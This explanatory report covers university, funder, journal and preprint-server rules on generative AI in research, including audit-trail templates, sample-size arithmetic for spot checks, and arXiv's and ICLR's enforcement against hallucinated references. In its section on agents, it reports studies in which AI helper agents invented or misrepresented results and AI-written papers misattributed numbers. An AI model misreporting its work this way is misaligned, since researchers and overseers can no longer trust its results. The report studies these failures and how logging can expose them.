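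Her university licenses a chatbot but lists it as approved only for internal documents. The Institute for Research Software notes that using personal data may require a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned) even when the university supplies the tool. So she asks the IT department about a model that runs on the university's own server. The department confirms that the model keeps no copies of prompts and has no web access, and approves it for special category data.

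The ethics approval is the bigger obstacle. The institute's guide advises researchers not to use AI "if this was not part of the original ethical approval". She applies to change the study, and the committee asks her to contact the nurses again. Twenty-four agree, four refuse and two don't reply. She summarises the interviews with the other six herself.

Before uploading the 24 transcripts, she removes the names of wards and hospitals from the text and the interview dates from the file names. She tests her prompts on invented transcripts and uploads the real ones only once the prompts work. Her application also says that a colleague will compare six randomly chosen summaries with the full transcripts and list every error. The record of the decision is less than a page long, and an auditor could check each entry against a contract, an email or the committee's letter.

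This might take weeks, and an impatient researcher would be tempted to skip it. Most of the delay comes from asking late. If she had planned for the chatbot before recruiting anyone, one paragraph in the consent form could have replaced the second round of letters.

### Theses

Doctoral students face the same data rules, plus others meant to show that the thesis is their own work. Some apply before the student uses AI. The Irish Universities Association's *High Level Principles for Postgraduate Researchers on the use of Generative AI* (2026) allow generative AI in doctoral research only after students consult their supervisors and get their approval. Simon Fraser University in Canada calls for the supervisor's "prior and explicit approval". HEC Montréal's *Guidelines on using generative artificial intelligence for research* require students to reach an agreement with their supervisors before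 starting, and a new one if their plans change.

Approval is easy to check if somebody has written it down. Spoken approval may satisfy the supervisor but will help neither side in a later dispute. At the University of Oulu (2026) in Finland, a supervision form must state whether responsible AI use has been discussed, which shows that the subject came up but not what anyone agreed.

Students also need to know which uses of AI are allowed. Royal Holloway, part of the University of London, sorts research activities into permitted and prohibited uses, and candidates declare at submission that any AI use was permitted. The University at Buffalo required its master's and doctoral programmes to publish thesis policies by autumn 2026, so that each discipline can set its own limits. The University of Alabama (2025) allows AI editing but not entire paragraphs written by AI. An examiner would have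 trouble applying this rule to a paragraph drafted by a chatbot and then reworked by the student.

Some universities now require AI declarations. Université Laval's *Mandatory disclosure on the use of generative AI* requires every master's and doctoral thesis submitted since the winter semester of 2026 to have a preface declaring the student's AI use or stating that there was none. The university delays the initial submission of any thesis without this preface. This comes close to a complete rule, since an administrator can check the preface in a minute and the consequence is mild enough to apply every time. McGill University's *Use of Generative AI for research* (2026) only recommends a statement.

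The University of Auckland's *Candidate Declaration on GenAI Use* (2026) gives candidates the exact wording to use. Since September, they have had to include the declaration with both their full thesis proposal and their finished thesis. One version states that the candidate used no generative AI in the research or the thesis except to improve spelling, punctuation and grammar. Asking twice is sensible because a committee that objects to the AI use declared in the proposal can still ask the student to change their plans.

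Dublin City University's *Guidance for Doctoral Students and Supervisors on Reporting Use of Gen AI* (2025) asks students to go beyond a declaration by reporting their prompts and outputs, commenting on how many rounds they went through, and reflecting critically on the tool's part in the work. Examiners can use the prompts, outputs and comments to choose questions, but the reflection is harder to assess, and a chatbot could write it.

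Unlike journal editors, examiners can question the author in person. The University of Oxford's science division tells research students to be ready for a nuanced discussion of AI use in the viva, the oral examination of a thesis, and invites examiners to raise it. An examiner might take an analysis that the student declared as AI-assisted and ask why the model excluded certain cases, or what would change if it had kept them. A student who never understood the analysis will struggle to answer. But the viva tests understanding and doesn't establish who wrote the text. A student who let a chatbot draft a chapter and then studied it carefully could answer well, while a nervous student who wrote every word might not. If a candidate can't defend the thesis, examiners therefore have better grounds for failing it than for finding that the candidate broke an AI rule.

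### How much the guidance leaves to researchers

Ohio State and Michigan may not be typical. Ganguly, Johri and colleagues (2025) analysed research guidelines, collected in July and August 2024, from 30 US universities in the top category for research activity. They identified themes in the documents, coded each university's guidance for them, and counted the results.

Of the 30 universities, 28 let researchers decide whether to use generative AI, and two prohibited it. Twenty-seven discussed problems with AI output, and 26 discussed what researchers should not enter into AI tools, but only 10 of those 26 mentioned data from human subjects. Only eight of the 30 gave procedures for acquiring AI tools. Twenty named who would be responsible for AI use, and seven of these also told the responsible people to discuss good practice with their staff.

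Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the guidance places the burden of compliance on individual researchers. Universities expected them to keep up with funder and publisher rules, learn how the models work and understand long terms of service. One guideline warned that people who accept a tool's online terms without university approval may be personally liable for complying with them. The guidance also lacked examples from daily work, and universities sometimes contradicted each other. Duke advised researchers to "Treat the AI as the author" when citing it, while other universities ruled out AI authorship.

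One argument for leaving decisions to researchers is that they know their data and their discipline better than a central office does. Ganguly and colleagues accept that clear instructions can be limiting, but think they at least give everyone common ground. Their study covers only public documents from well-funded universities and didn't examine what researchers did with the advice. The guidance they studied is also more than two years old, and some universities have since moved part of the work to an office, as Michigan's new application form shows.

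Some of the burden can't move, because it consists of judgement. The Irish principles ask students to use AI "thoughtfully, ethically and transparently", and the European Commission's May guidelines ask researchers to "maintain a critical approach" to AI output. An integrity office could show that a researcher used an unlisted tool, put the wrong class of data into it or started without the committee's letter, but not that she failed to be thoughtful. Universities can reasonably keep both vague and checkable requirements, as long as they don't discipline anyone for breaching the vague ones.

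Even the checkable steps depend on what researchers report. If a researcher selects the option for no AI use on Michigan's form, the committee has no reason to look further. A university could find some undeclared use by comparing approved studies with the usage logs of its own tools, but those logs would not cover chatbots on researchers' own phones.

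## Records of AI use that another person can check

Editors, examiners and integrity officers can check a researcher's account of AI use only if someone recorded that use during the work. An audit trail is a set of dated records that another person can use to reconstruct what an AI tool did and see who checked the result.

### What an audit trail holds

*AI tools for research*, a guide from the AI Usage Cards project at the University of Göttingen, has one of the most detailed templates for recording AI use. Researchers fill in one row for each task they give an AI tool. They enter the date, the project stage, the tool with its provider and version, the material they put in, the task, the output they used, what they changed or rejected, and who checked the output and how. They also note whether the input was private or unpublished, where the disclosure belongs in the paper, and where they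 saved the prompt.

In this invented entry, a team is reviewing studies of exercise programmes meant to prevent falls among older people. It has used a language model for the first screening, in which reviewers decide from titles and abstracts which studies to read in full.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and user | 3 November 2026, LM |
| Stage | First screening of titles and abstracts |
| Tool and version | Qwen3.8 27B, an open model, on the department's own server; randomness set to zero |
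| Input | 2,400 records exported from two databases on 30 October (records_30oct.csv) |
| Task | Mark each record "keep" or "exclude" against five criteria and name any criterion it fails |
| Output | 200 keep, 2,200 exclude (screening_run2.csv) |
| Changes | In a trial run on 2 November, the model wrongly excluded four studies that called falls "slips" or "trips". LM added both words to the prompt and ran all 2,400 records again. After reading the 200 kept abstracts, TK dropped 61. |
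| Verification | TK read all 200 kept abstracts. TK also read 59 exclusions that a script picked at random, without seeing the model's reasons, and found none that met the criteria. |
| Disclosure | Methods section and study flow diagram |
| Private data | None; published abstracts only |
| Saved records | Both prompts, both output files, and the sampling script with its random seed |

An outsider could repeat much of this work. The file names identify the exact input, and the saved seed makes the script pick the same 59 abstracts again. The line about slips and trips may be the most useful, because a sceptical reader can see where the model went wrong and could look for studies that used the word "stumbles". "Used AI for screening and checked the results" would also be true, but it would not give a reader enough detail to check the work.

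### What a reader can test in a verification statement

Readers of the published paper usually see only a sentence or two about verification. Weaver and colleagues included four sample statements in their July 2026 consultation and labelled them generic, rigorous or descriptive.

| Sample statement, shortened | What a reader could test |
|---|---|
| Generic: the authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content | Almost nothing, though an obvious error in the paper would cast doubt on it |
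| Rigorous: at least two authors reviewed all AI content and verified it against primary sources, with benchmarks "where applicable", and all co-authors approved it | Whether claims match the sources cited for them, but not who reviewed them or what the benchmarks were |
| Descriptive: Author A re-ran all analyses with established scripts and validated the results against raw data; Author B compared AI-assisted interpretations with known material properties and earlier studies | The analyses, if the scripts and data are public; the comparison, by asking Author B which studies it used |
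| Descriptive: Author X removed biased wording from AI-generated survey questions and pilot-tested them; Author Y checked every cited study against the original publication | The references, by looking them up; the survey, by asking for the earlier draft and the pilot results |

The "rigorous" statement commits its authors to the most work, but a team could paste it into any paper. At ICLR 2026, 95 submissions carried one identical disclosure. Copying Author A's statement is risky because it would be false in most other papers. However, it doesn't name the scripts or give the number of results that failed the authors' checks and were dropped.

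A statement that authors checked AI output would be stronger with numbers. For example, "TK read 59 of the 2,200 excluded abstracts and found no errors" gives a reader a sample size to judge and a person to ask. The consultation also asks whether authors should report which AI outputs they could not fully check, which would be more informative than another assurance that they checked the work.

Even people who recommend detailed logs can suggest generic wording for the disclosure itself. AI Usage Cards' *AI Transparency Requirements for Journal Submissions* tells researchers to keep a running log, then offers a template in which all AI content was "reviewed, verified, and revised by the authors". An author who follows both would have a record of the checks but leave it out of the paper.

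### The arithmetic of a spot check

TK's sample of 59 is the smallest that supports a particular claim. Suppose 5 per cent of the model's exclusions were wrong. Each abstract picked at random would then have a 0.95 chance of being a correct exclusion, and the chance that all 59 were correct would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If the error rate were 5 per cent or more, a sample of 59 would be free of errors less than one time in twenty. If the team finds no errors in a sample of that size, it can therefore rule out such a rate with 95 per cent confidence. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, since 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051.

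For any other error rate *p*, the sample size is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up:

| Error rate to exclude | Random entries needed, all correct |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 2% or more | 149 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same sample sizes. If the team found one error in 59, it could exclude only error rates above about 7.8 per cent. To exclude rates above 5 per cent while allowing for one error, it would have needed a sample of 93. The team has to fix the sample size in advance, because if it keeps sampling until the results look good, it will overstate its confidence.

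A sample of 59 is probably too small for this review. An error rate just under 5 per cent would mean that the model had wrongly excluded up to 109 of the 2,200 studies, and the team has only 139 left after reading the ones the model kept. If a sample of 299 contained no errors, that maximum would fall to 21. Checking 299 abstracts at a minute each would take five hours, compared with almost 37 hours for all the exclusions.

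A spot check also can't find work that nobody logged. If a third author screened another 300 records with a different chatbot and didn't log it, every sample from the log could still be free of errors. The check can't catch an error that the checker shares with the model, such as a misreading of the third criterion. It counts all errors equally, although leaving out one large trial may matter more than leaving out ten small ones. The result applies to one run, so a new prompt or model needs a new sample.

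### How records get lost

Many AI tools do not keep records for long, or keep them where a university cannot reach them. In *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI*, a law firm's advice to organisations, Ramsden and Loring (2026) warn that much of the information these tools create "is built to disappear" or survives where the organisation did not expect it. In research, evidence may be on personal devices or outside platforms, or in browser sessions or temporary chats, according to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance* by the consultancy Ankura.

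Researchers can't make up for missing records later by working backwards from the results. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kalinin and colleagues, who tried to reconstruct decisions made during microscope experiments from the instruments' logs but could not fully recover the reasons for them.

A supplier can withdraw or update a model, and the same model may answer the same prompt differently on another day. Some platforms don't disclose which model they use. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a company that makes AI research software, compares the company's product with two competing platforms. One showed no version number, and the researchers did not record the version of the other. Since even people writing about record-keeping can fail to record a version, a rule should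 probably make it a compulsory field and accept "not shown" as an answer.

A rule that requires authors to make AI output reproducible would therefore often be impossible to follow. Even ordinary research code is often not reproducible. Brueckner and colleagues cite a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (files that combine code and results) whose listed software could still be installed, and only 879 of them, about 8 per cent, reproduced the original result. A more realistic rule would require authors to save the output, so that a checker can compare it with the source material even if the model no longer exists. The review team can also keep a copy of its model, because it runs an open model on its own server.

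Logs can also leak private data. A transcript of a chat about patient records needs the same protection as the records. Researchers can describe sensitive input in the log instead of copying it, and add a fingerprint of the file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor with permission to see the original can recompute the code to confirm that the file is the same, while the log reveals nothing about the patients.

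### Usage cards and automatic logs

Few readers would want a project's whole log. *AI Usage Cards* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard summary to go with a paper. Authors fill in an online questionnaire with six blocks: project details; ideas and literature review; methods and experiments; writing and presentation; code and data; and ethics. In each block, they classify AI's contribution as new content, a revision of their own content, or a comparison of two or more pieces of content. The card also lists people to contact if problems arise. Wahle and colleagues estimate that the questionnaire takes less than five minutes.

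The service exports cards in machine-readable formats, so a publisher could search thousands of them more easily than free-text statements. But an author who fills in a card from memory produces a disclosure statement with no evidence behind it. The project's newer guide partly addresses this by having authors fill in the card from the log. A journal could also require each line of the card to cite a log entry.

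Software can also keep the log, so researchers don't have to remember to do it. K-Dense BYOK, the program that Brueckner and colleagues describe, runs on the researcher's computer and records each action of its AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running code and reading files. Each line of the log gives the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and a fingerprint of each file the agent read or wrote. The agent also writes a notebook explaining its reasoning, but it has no tool for writing to the log because the designers did not want it to be able to write the evidence about itself.

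The program labels each link between an action and a file according to the evidence for it. "Observed" means the program itself detected the change, "inferred" means a neighbouring step might have caused the change, and "declared" means the only evidence is the agent's own report. If someone regenerates a figure after the agent has cited it in the notebook, the program marks the citation as out of date.

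Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that the log does not yet capture the software environment, which another person would need to rerun the analysis, and that the program reconstructs helper agents' actions afterwards instead of monitoring them as they work. The company's product scored higher than both competitors in its own comparison on 20 research tasks, but the scoring covered the files each system delivered and did not test whether the log helped anyone find errors. The log is also stored in a folder that the researcher controls, so it is better evidence of an agent's carelessness than of the researcher's dishonesty.

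### Agents that take thousands of steps

People can't log every step of an agent's work by hand. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes automated manufacturing runs in which an agent makes a decision for each layer of a printed object, over up to thousands of rounds. Its proposed format links every prompt and response to the decision that followed, so a user can trace a bad result to its cause. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, argues for a broader record because many models that steer experiments don't use prompts. For those, the record would link the model's state and the scientific input to the decision rule, the action and the outcome.

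Complete records can reveal things that a finished paper doesn't show. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers read the agents' raw model calls and all their code, and found five cases in which a helper agent had misrepresented or invented a result. The supervising agent had caught all five, so none reached the final draft.

Reading everything takes too long for most projects, and searching the files for a reported number is a poor substitute. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied nine AI agents that each wrote one paper on each of 15 open research problems. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. The researchers then checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program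 that only checked whether a number appeared in the files accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of these misattributed numbers.

An audit trail has to connect each reported number to the run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that looks for this connection, and human checkers agreed with it on 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. An editor who uses such a tool should ask the authors about an uncertified number rather than accuse them, since most such accusations would be wrong.

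The layout of the record also matters. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers planted errors in claims from three AI research systems and had other agents look for them in the systems' records. The checkers did worse on two of the systems than on the third, and the researchers concluded that a record must also make the relevant evidence easy to find. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built software that stores the evidence for each claim during the work. In their audit, between 3.6 and 16.7 per cent of the software's claims did not match their sources, code or experiments, depending on the task. Three other systems did worse in every comparison, though the test covered only three fields.

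Luthra and colleagues audited a project in which one scientist directed a team of AI agents through more than 50 hours of X-ray experiments. The software saved every message, and another AI system used the messages to work out who had proposed, decided and corrected what. Between 59 and 68 per cent of the error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions drew on somebody else's input. A disclosure that "an AI agent assisted with the measurements" would be accurate but would leave out all of these details.

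Because an AI model did most of the sorting, the audit needs checking too. Luthra and colleagues had people and two models from another company label samples of the same material. An outside auditor could also check the reconstruction by picking decisions from it at random and tracing each one back to the original messages.

### What US guidance counts as a research record

The US Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025) explains what universities should secure when someone alleges misconduct in research funded by the Public Health Service. The regulation defines a research record as data or results "that embody the facts resulting from scientific inquiry", and the examples include raw and processed data, laboratory notebooks, theses, manuscripts and reports of lab meetings. Prompts and AI outputs are not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. The office also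 tells universities to collect "whatever the researcher used to generate data, document results, and draw conclusions". That wording would cover a prompt used to screen 2,400 abstracts, but probably not a chat about the paper's title.

For laboratory and clinical studies, the office wants an audit trail that covers the whole study and ideally lets a reviewer trace a questioned figure back to its source data. It asks for raw files with their metadata (such as when someone created or changed a file) and does not accept screenshots instead. By the same logic, an exported chat file with its dates is better evidence than a screenshot of the conversation.

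None of this requires researchers to keep an AI log. The guidance is non-binding, and its seven-year retention period covers evidence that a university has already secured for a case. The office released separate guidance on generative AI in August 2026. Ankura says that guidance does not specify which AI materials to keep, and advises universities to decide for themselves. Their decisions will affect researchers who later need the records to defend themselves.

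Surveys suggest that many researchers keep few or no records of their AI use. In Enago's *97% Have Embraced AI. 99% Question It*, 51 per cent of 457 respondents said they document their prompts and tool versions. In the Oxford University Press survey, 36 per cent said they record their AI use as they go. Enago sells editing services to researchers, and its respondents included editors and policymakers, so its figure may not represent working scientists. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and a respondent who once saved a chat might count that as documentation.

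### Matching the record to the risk

Weaver and colleagues report that some researchers consider this documentation disproportionate or even excessive. They have a point, since logging every AI suggestion in a word processor would take more time than the suggestions save. Detailed requirements may also be hardest to meet for researchers without data managers or institutional software, and the consultation's first round led to the conclusion that a global standard should not be harder to follow where infrastructure is limited.

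One reply is to record less. AI Usage Cards tells researchers to save prompts and outputs only when the tool shaped the research content, such as data labels, analysis code or text they copied into the draft, and not to archive every spelling suggestion. Its estimate of less than a minute per log row seems right for a language edit, but the screening entry above might take ten minutes.

Another approach is to keep records without publishing them. One option the consultation gives respondents is for authors to record their checks but show them only to investigators. Authors would not have to polish their logs for readers, and their unpublished ideas would be protected, but ordinary readers would have to trust that someone could inspect the records.

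The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) provides a test for deciding what to keep. It binds US federal agencies, not universities, but universities could easily use the same test. Using an AI tool does not in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or output becomes one depends on what people do with it, for example whether they rely on it in a decision or circulate it to others. In one example, an employee asks an AI system some early questions for a white paper, then changes topic and never uses the answers, so she probably has no record to keep. Agencies can also destroy some short-lived records once they have served their purpose.

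A university could combine these ideas in a rule with three levels:

> Researchers need not record spelling and grammar corrections, or AI output they did not use. If they use AI wording, search terms or ideas in a project, they must add a dated row to the project's log. If AI output becomes data, or produces or changes a result, they must also save the prompt and output, name the person who checked it, and state how many items that person checked and how many were wrong. The project leader must store the log on a university system and supply it within 14 days of a request from the integrity office.

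An integrity officer could test this rule by picking a published result at random and asking for its records. The first boundary would cause some arguments, since researchers may disagree about whether they "used" an idea. But it would settle the case of the biologist who asked a chatbot to explain an odd result and then tested one of its suggestions. He used the idea when he designed the experiment, so he would have to log it then, while he could still find the chat.

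## False references, leftover chatbot text and submission limits

Disclosure forms, checklists and logs depend on what researchers report about their own work. Some organisations have written rules about things anyone can see or count, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or a third submission in one month. Most of these rules permit AI use and penalise visible errors or too many submissions, so nobody has to find out how the author worked.

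### arXiv's one-year ban

The best-known example is arXiv's one-year ban for "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked an LLM's output, such as hallucinated references or leftover chatbot remarks. Thomas Dietterich, who chaired the server's computer science section, announced the ban on X, writing that with such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper". 404 Media quotes two of his examples of such remarks. In one, the chatbot offers to revise a summary it has just written, and in the other, it tells the author to replace the illustrative numbers in a table with real ones.

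The test is whether authors checked the paper, and arXiv still lets them use AI. An author who had a chatbot draft a whole paper, then read it closely and corrected it, is safe from this penalty, while one who wrote every sentence but let a chatbot format the bibliography may not be. This fits arXiv's older principle that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it, though it seems backwards to anyone who mainly objects to AI writing.

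arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can complain about papers already online, according to CERN Courier. A moderator who finds the evidence can't impose the ban alone. A section chair has to confirm it, and the author can appeal, as The Next Web reports. Requiring two people to agree should prevent some wrongful bans, though it also uses the time of two people in every case.

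Leftover chatbot text is stronger evidence than a false reference. Almost the only innocent explanation for it is that the paper is about chatbots and quotes one, which a moderator would see at once. A false reference takes more work to confirm, because the moderator has to establish that the cited work does not exist. It also doesn't prove that an LLM was involved, since people invented and garbled references long before ChatGPT.

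The consequences are less clear than the trigger, because two accounts of them differ. Dietterich's announcement requires peer-reviewed acceptance for everything an author posts after the ban. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, gave CERN Courier a milder version. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and "in a number of cases" arXiv will require peer-reviewed work from them, typically until they have submitted three such papers. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Dietterich set out the rule in a social media thread and not on a formal page of arXiv's site. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv already penalised breaches of its code of conduct but had no standard sanctions for careless AI use until recently, and that it was publicising the new sanctions as a deterrent. Publishing the terms on its site would help deter careless use and take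 almost no effort.

### Co-authors who didn't write the reference

arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible for a paper. Sigurðsson said this applies only if everyone listed agreed to be an author, which may not be true of a fabricated paper. He called adding someone without their knowledge "a major academic misconduct" that would generally lead arXiv to contact the institutions concerned.

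arXiv would not suspend every author in a collaboration of thousands, such as those in particle physics. It would leave the collaboration to identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main sanction, though arXiv might suspend that person too. Sigurðsson said there had been several cases of members skipping their collaboration's internal clearance, and of outsiders listing a collaboration that knew nothing about the paper.

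ScienceAlert reported the objection that co-authors trust one another to handle their own specialties, so banning dozens or hundreds of people for one person's false reference is harsh. This is a better argument against joint liability for a flawed analysis than for a false reference. A statistician may be unable to judge a geneticist's experiment, but can check in a minute whether a cited paper exists. Joint liability also gives each author a reason to check, and arXiv usually can't tell who inserted the reference. Joint liability is hardest to defend when a supervisor adds three citations on the night of submission and a doctoral student is banned from posting for a year. The exemption for very large teams needs a size threshold, because a group of 40 can't tell from Sigurðsson's account how arXiv would treat it.

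### How many bans the rule would require

Reese Richardson doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale, citing a study co-written by arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg. In that study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, two other preprint servers and PubMed Central, a library of biomedical articles. They found that false references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched no known work rose by 3.6 percentage points between 2020 and 2025, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by only 0.1 points.

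If the same 3.6 per cent of the 40,363 submissions that arXiv received in September 2026 contained a false reference, that would be about 1,450 papers in a month. If a moderator and a section chair each spent 15 minutes on every paper, the work would take 725 hours, before any appeals. This estimate is rough, because the rate may have changed since 2025 and some papers would be cleared on closer inspection. arXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators already handle about 1,000 manuscripts a day, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet summarising a report in *Nature*.

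Before the ban, moderation caught few of these references. In the 30,981 rejected arXiv manuscripts for which Zhao and colleagues had data, false references were 4.5 times as common as in accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8 per cent of all non-existent references still got through. Moderators were rejecting bad papers, which tended to have bad references as well, rather than checking for false references.

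arXiv does not appear to have published a count of its bans. 澎湃新闻 reports that it banned a batch of authors with hallucinated references in May, without saying how many. A count would let outsiders judge whether Richardson was right, and it would help with deterrence, because authors could compare it with the number of offending papers. If arXiv banned the authors of 100 papers out of 1,450 in a month, the risk would be about 7 per cent per paper. That might be enough to frighten a machine-learning researcher who depends on arXiv, and too little to worry a paper mill, a business that sells authorship and can open new accounts.

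Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that sells AI-assisted peer review, told *Nature* that banned researchers will take their work elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to host it.

The ban will probably affect mostly inexperienced researchers. On arXiv, last authors on papers with false references had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and 32 per cent had published none. Small teams also had higher rates of false references. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer authors know the literature less well and find it harder to spot a reference that doesn't exist.

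### How to check a reference

Software usually does the first check. It extracts the reference list and splits each entry into title, authors, year, journal and identifier, which is most often a DOI, a permanent code that publishers assign to each article. It looks up the identifier and compares the record it finds with the entry. It also searches for the title in databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and accepts a close match. If these searches fail, it searches the web. A person then checks the remaining unmatched entries by following the link, searching again and looking through the cited journal's archive.

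Anyone checking a reference should compare several of its fields, because AI-generated references often combine pieces of real ones. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found himself cited in a dental journal. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), reports that the cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the entry named *Nature* as the journal and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. A search on the title alone might have missed the error.

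In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the first database search matched 95.1 per cent of references. Many of the rest were websites, reports or titles that the software had read wrongly. After an LLM removed entries that were not academic works and cleaned up the titles, only 1.54 per cent remained unmatched, and the team looked for those on Google Scholar. They then measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT, instead of counting every leftover entry as false. This removes ordinary errors from the total but can't show which references are fake, so the method can measure a trend but can't help decide whether to ban somebody.

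Real references can fail these checks for ordinary reasons. ICLR's software flagged papers whose authors had translated a foreign title into English. Other entries cite journals that the databases don't cover, or use a citation style that the software can't read. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a free checker, which marked seven as suspicious, though all seven were real. In several cases the paper's title had changed between versions or the entry had no DOI, and one title was missing a word, so "Cite Unseen" appeared as "Unseen".

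Tay's tools retrieve papers from a database before citing them, so there were probably no fabrications to find, which would make every alarm false. The *Nature* journalists, by contrast, started with more than 4,000 publications from 2025 that had been screened by Grounded AI, a company that sells checking software, and checked the 100 that its software ranked as most suspicious. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65, cleared 22 and could not decide about 13. A journal that had rejected all 100 automatically would have been wrong at least 22 times.

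False references can also pass these checks. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite the listed work. Their own pipeline accepted a title if several papers had cited it consistently, so it would count a frequently cited false reference as real. Checks of this kind also can't catch a real paper that doesn't support the claim attached to it, which Zhao and colleagues think is a more common problem.

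### How common false references are

Estimates of how common false references are differ because researchers count different things:

| Papers | Date | False references | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv preprints | August 2025 | 0.39% of references | Zhao and colleagues |
| SSRN preprints (mainly social science) | August 2025 | 1.91% of references | Zhao and colleagues |
| PubMed Central articles | August 2025 | 0.27% of references | Zhao and colleagues |
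| PubMed Central articles, in a *Lancet* study | 2023; 2025; early 2026 | 1 in 2,828 papers; 1 in 458; 1 in 277 | Tay |
| More than 4,000 works from five large publishers | 2025 | At least 65 works, or about 1.6% | Naddaf and Quill |
| Nearly 18,000 papers at three computer science conferences | 2024; 2025 | About 0.3% of papers; 2.6% | Naddaf and Quill |

Every study that measured a trend found that false references are increasing, and Zhao and colleagues estimated a total of 146,932 across their four collections in 2025. How common they are is much less certain, because two studies of PubMed Central got very different results. The articles that Zhao and colleagues sampled had about 51 references each, so their rate of 0.27 per cent means roughly 14 false references per 100 articles. The *Lancet* team found about one per 200 articles in late 2025, a rate some 27 times lower. It counted specific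 references that it had identified as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess of titles that nobody could match. An editor deciding about one author needs evidence that specific references were fabricated, so the number of provable cases may be far smaller than 146,932.

Journals receive more false references than they publish. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because they contained false references. Grounded AI's co-founder says its software flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published work. Publishers seem to catch many of these problems before publication, but when Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, 85.3 per cent of those references remained.

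### What ICLR and ACL did

ICLR's original rules for its 2026 conference required authors to disclose any use of an LLM and made them responsible for whatever it produced. In November 2025, after complaints about AI-written papers, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers with extensive, undisclosed LLM use. Software that detects AI-written text can be wrong, and ICLR planned to use it only to choose papers for a closer look. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers, then had to find concrete evidence, such as false claims or hallucinated references, before ICLR acted.

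The ban on undisclosed use therefore depended on the rule about errors, and an author who hid extensive AI use but left no visible mistake was unlikely to be penalised. In its account of the results, ICLR (2026) wrote that it enforced the policies largely by flagging AI-written reviews and finding references to non-existent publications. It did not report how many papers it rejected for undisclosed use, although about 36 per cent of submissions had no AI statement.

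For the reference check, GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, screened more than 700,000 citations in the submissions and flagged 9,000 (1.3 per cent) across about 1,000 manuscripts. An area chair checked the flagged references, then the programme chairs checked them again, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed false reference and allowed appeals.

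The conference desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds, and declined to tell *Nature* how many of these had false references. At least about 220 of the 1,000 flagged manuscripts therefore escaped rejection, either because people cleared them or because their authors withdrew them first. The software's flags alone would have been a poor basis for rejecting papers.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs a leading conference on language processing, ran its check much later. While preparing the final versions of papers for its 2026 meeting, it found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent work. Software flagged the papers and senior organisers confirmed each case. The ACL statement says the organisers rejected them even though some authors might already have booked travel. The ACL later decided that the authors would have to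 go through the normal resubmission process. Checking at submission would have spared reviewers from assessing these papers.

ACL's wording is better than arXiv's in that it treats a non-existent reference as a violation "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so nobody has to prove where it came from. arXiv's test covers unchecked LLM output, so an author could claim that the mistake was their own. Neither conference had to decide whether a false reference also counts as research misconduct before rejecting a paper.

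### Two rules in one NIH notice

In notice NOT-OD-25-132, NIH banned applications "substantially developed by AI", or with sections that were, and limited each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) to six applications a year. Both rules took effect with applications due on 25 September 2025. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count toward the limit, while training grants and conference grants are exempt from it (NIH, 2025).

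Anyone with access to the application records can check the cap by listing the applications that name the investigator, removing the exempt types and counting the rest. A second official would get the same number, and the investigator can do the count before applying. The rule still needed a definition of "year". *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, from the University of California, San Francisco, explains that the count follows the agency's review rounds, so an application due in June 2026 counts towards 2027. An investigator going by the ordinary calendar could get the total wrong, but publishing the dates settles the question for everyone.

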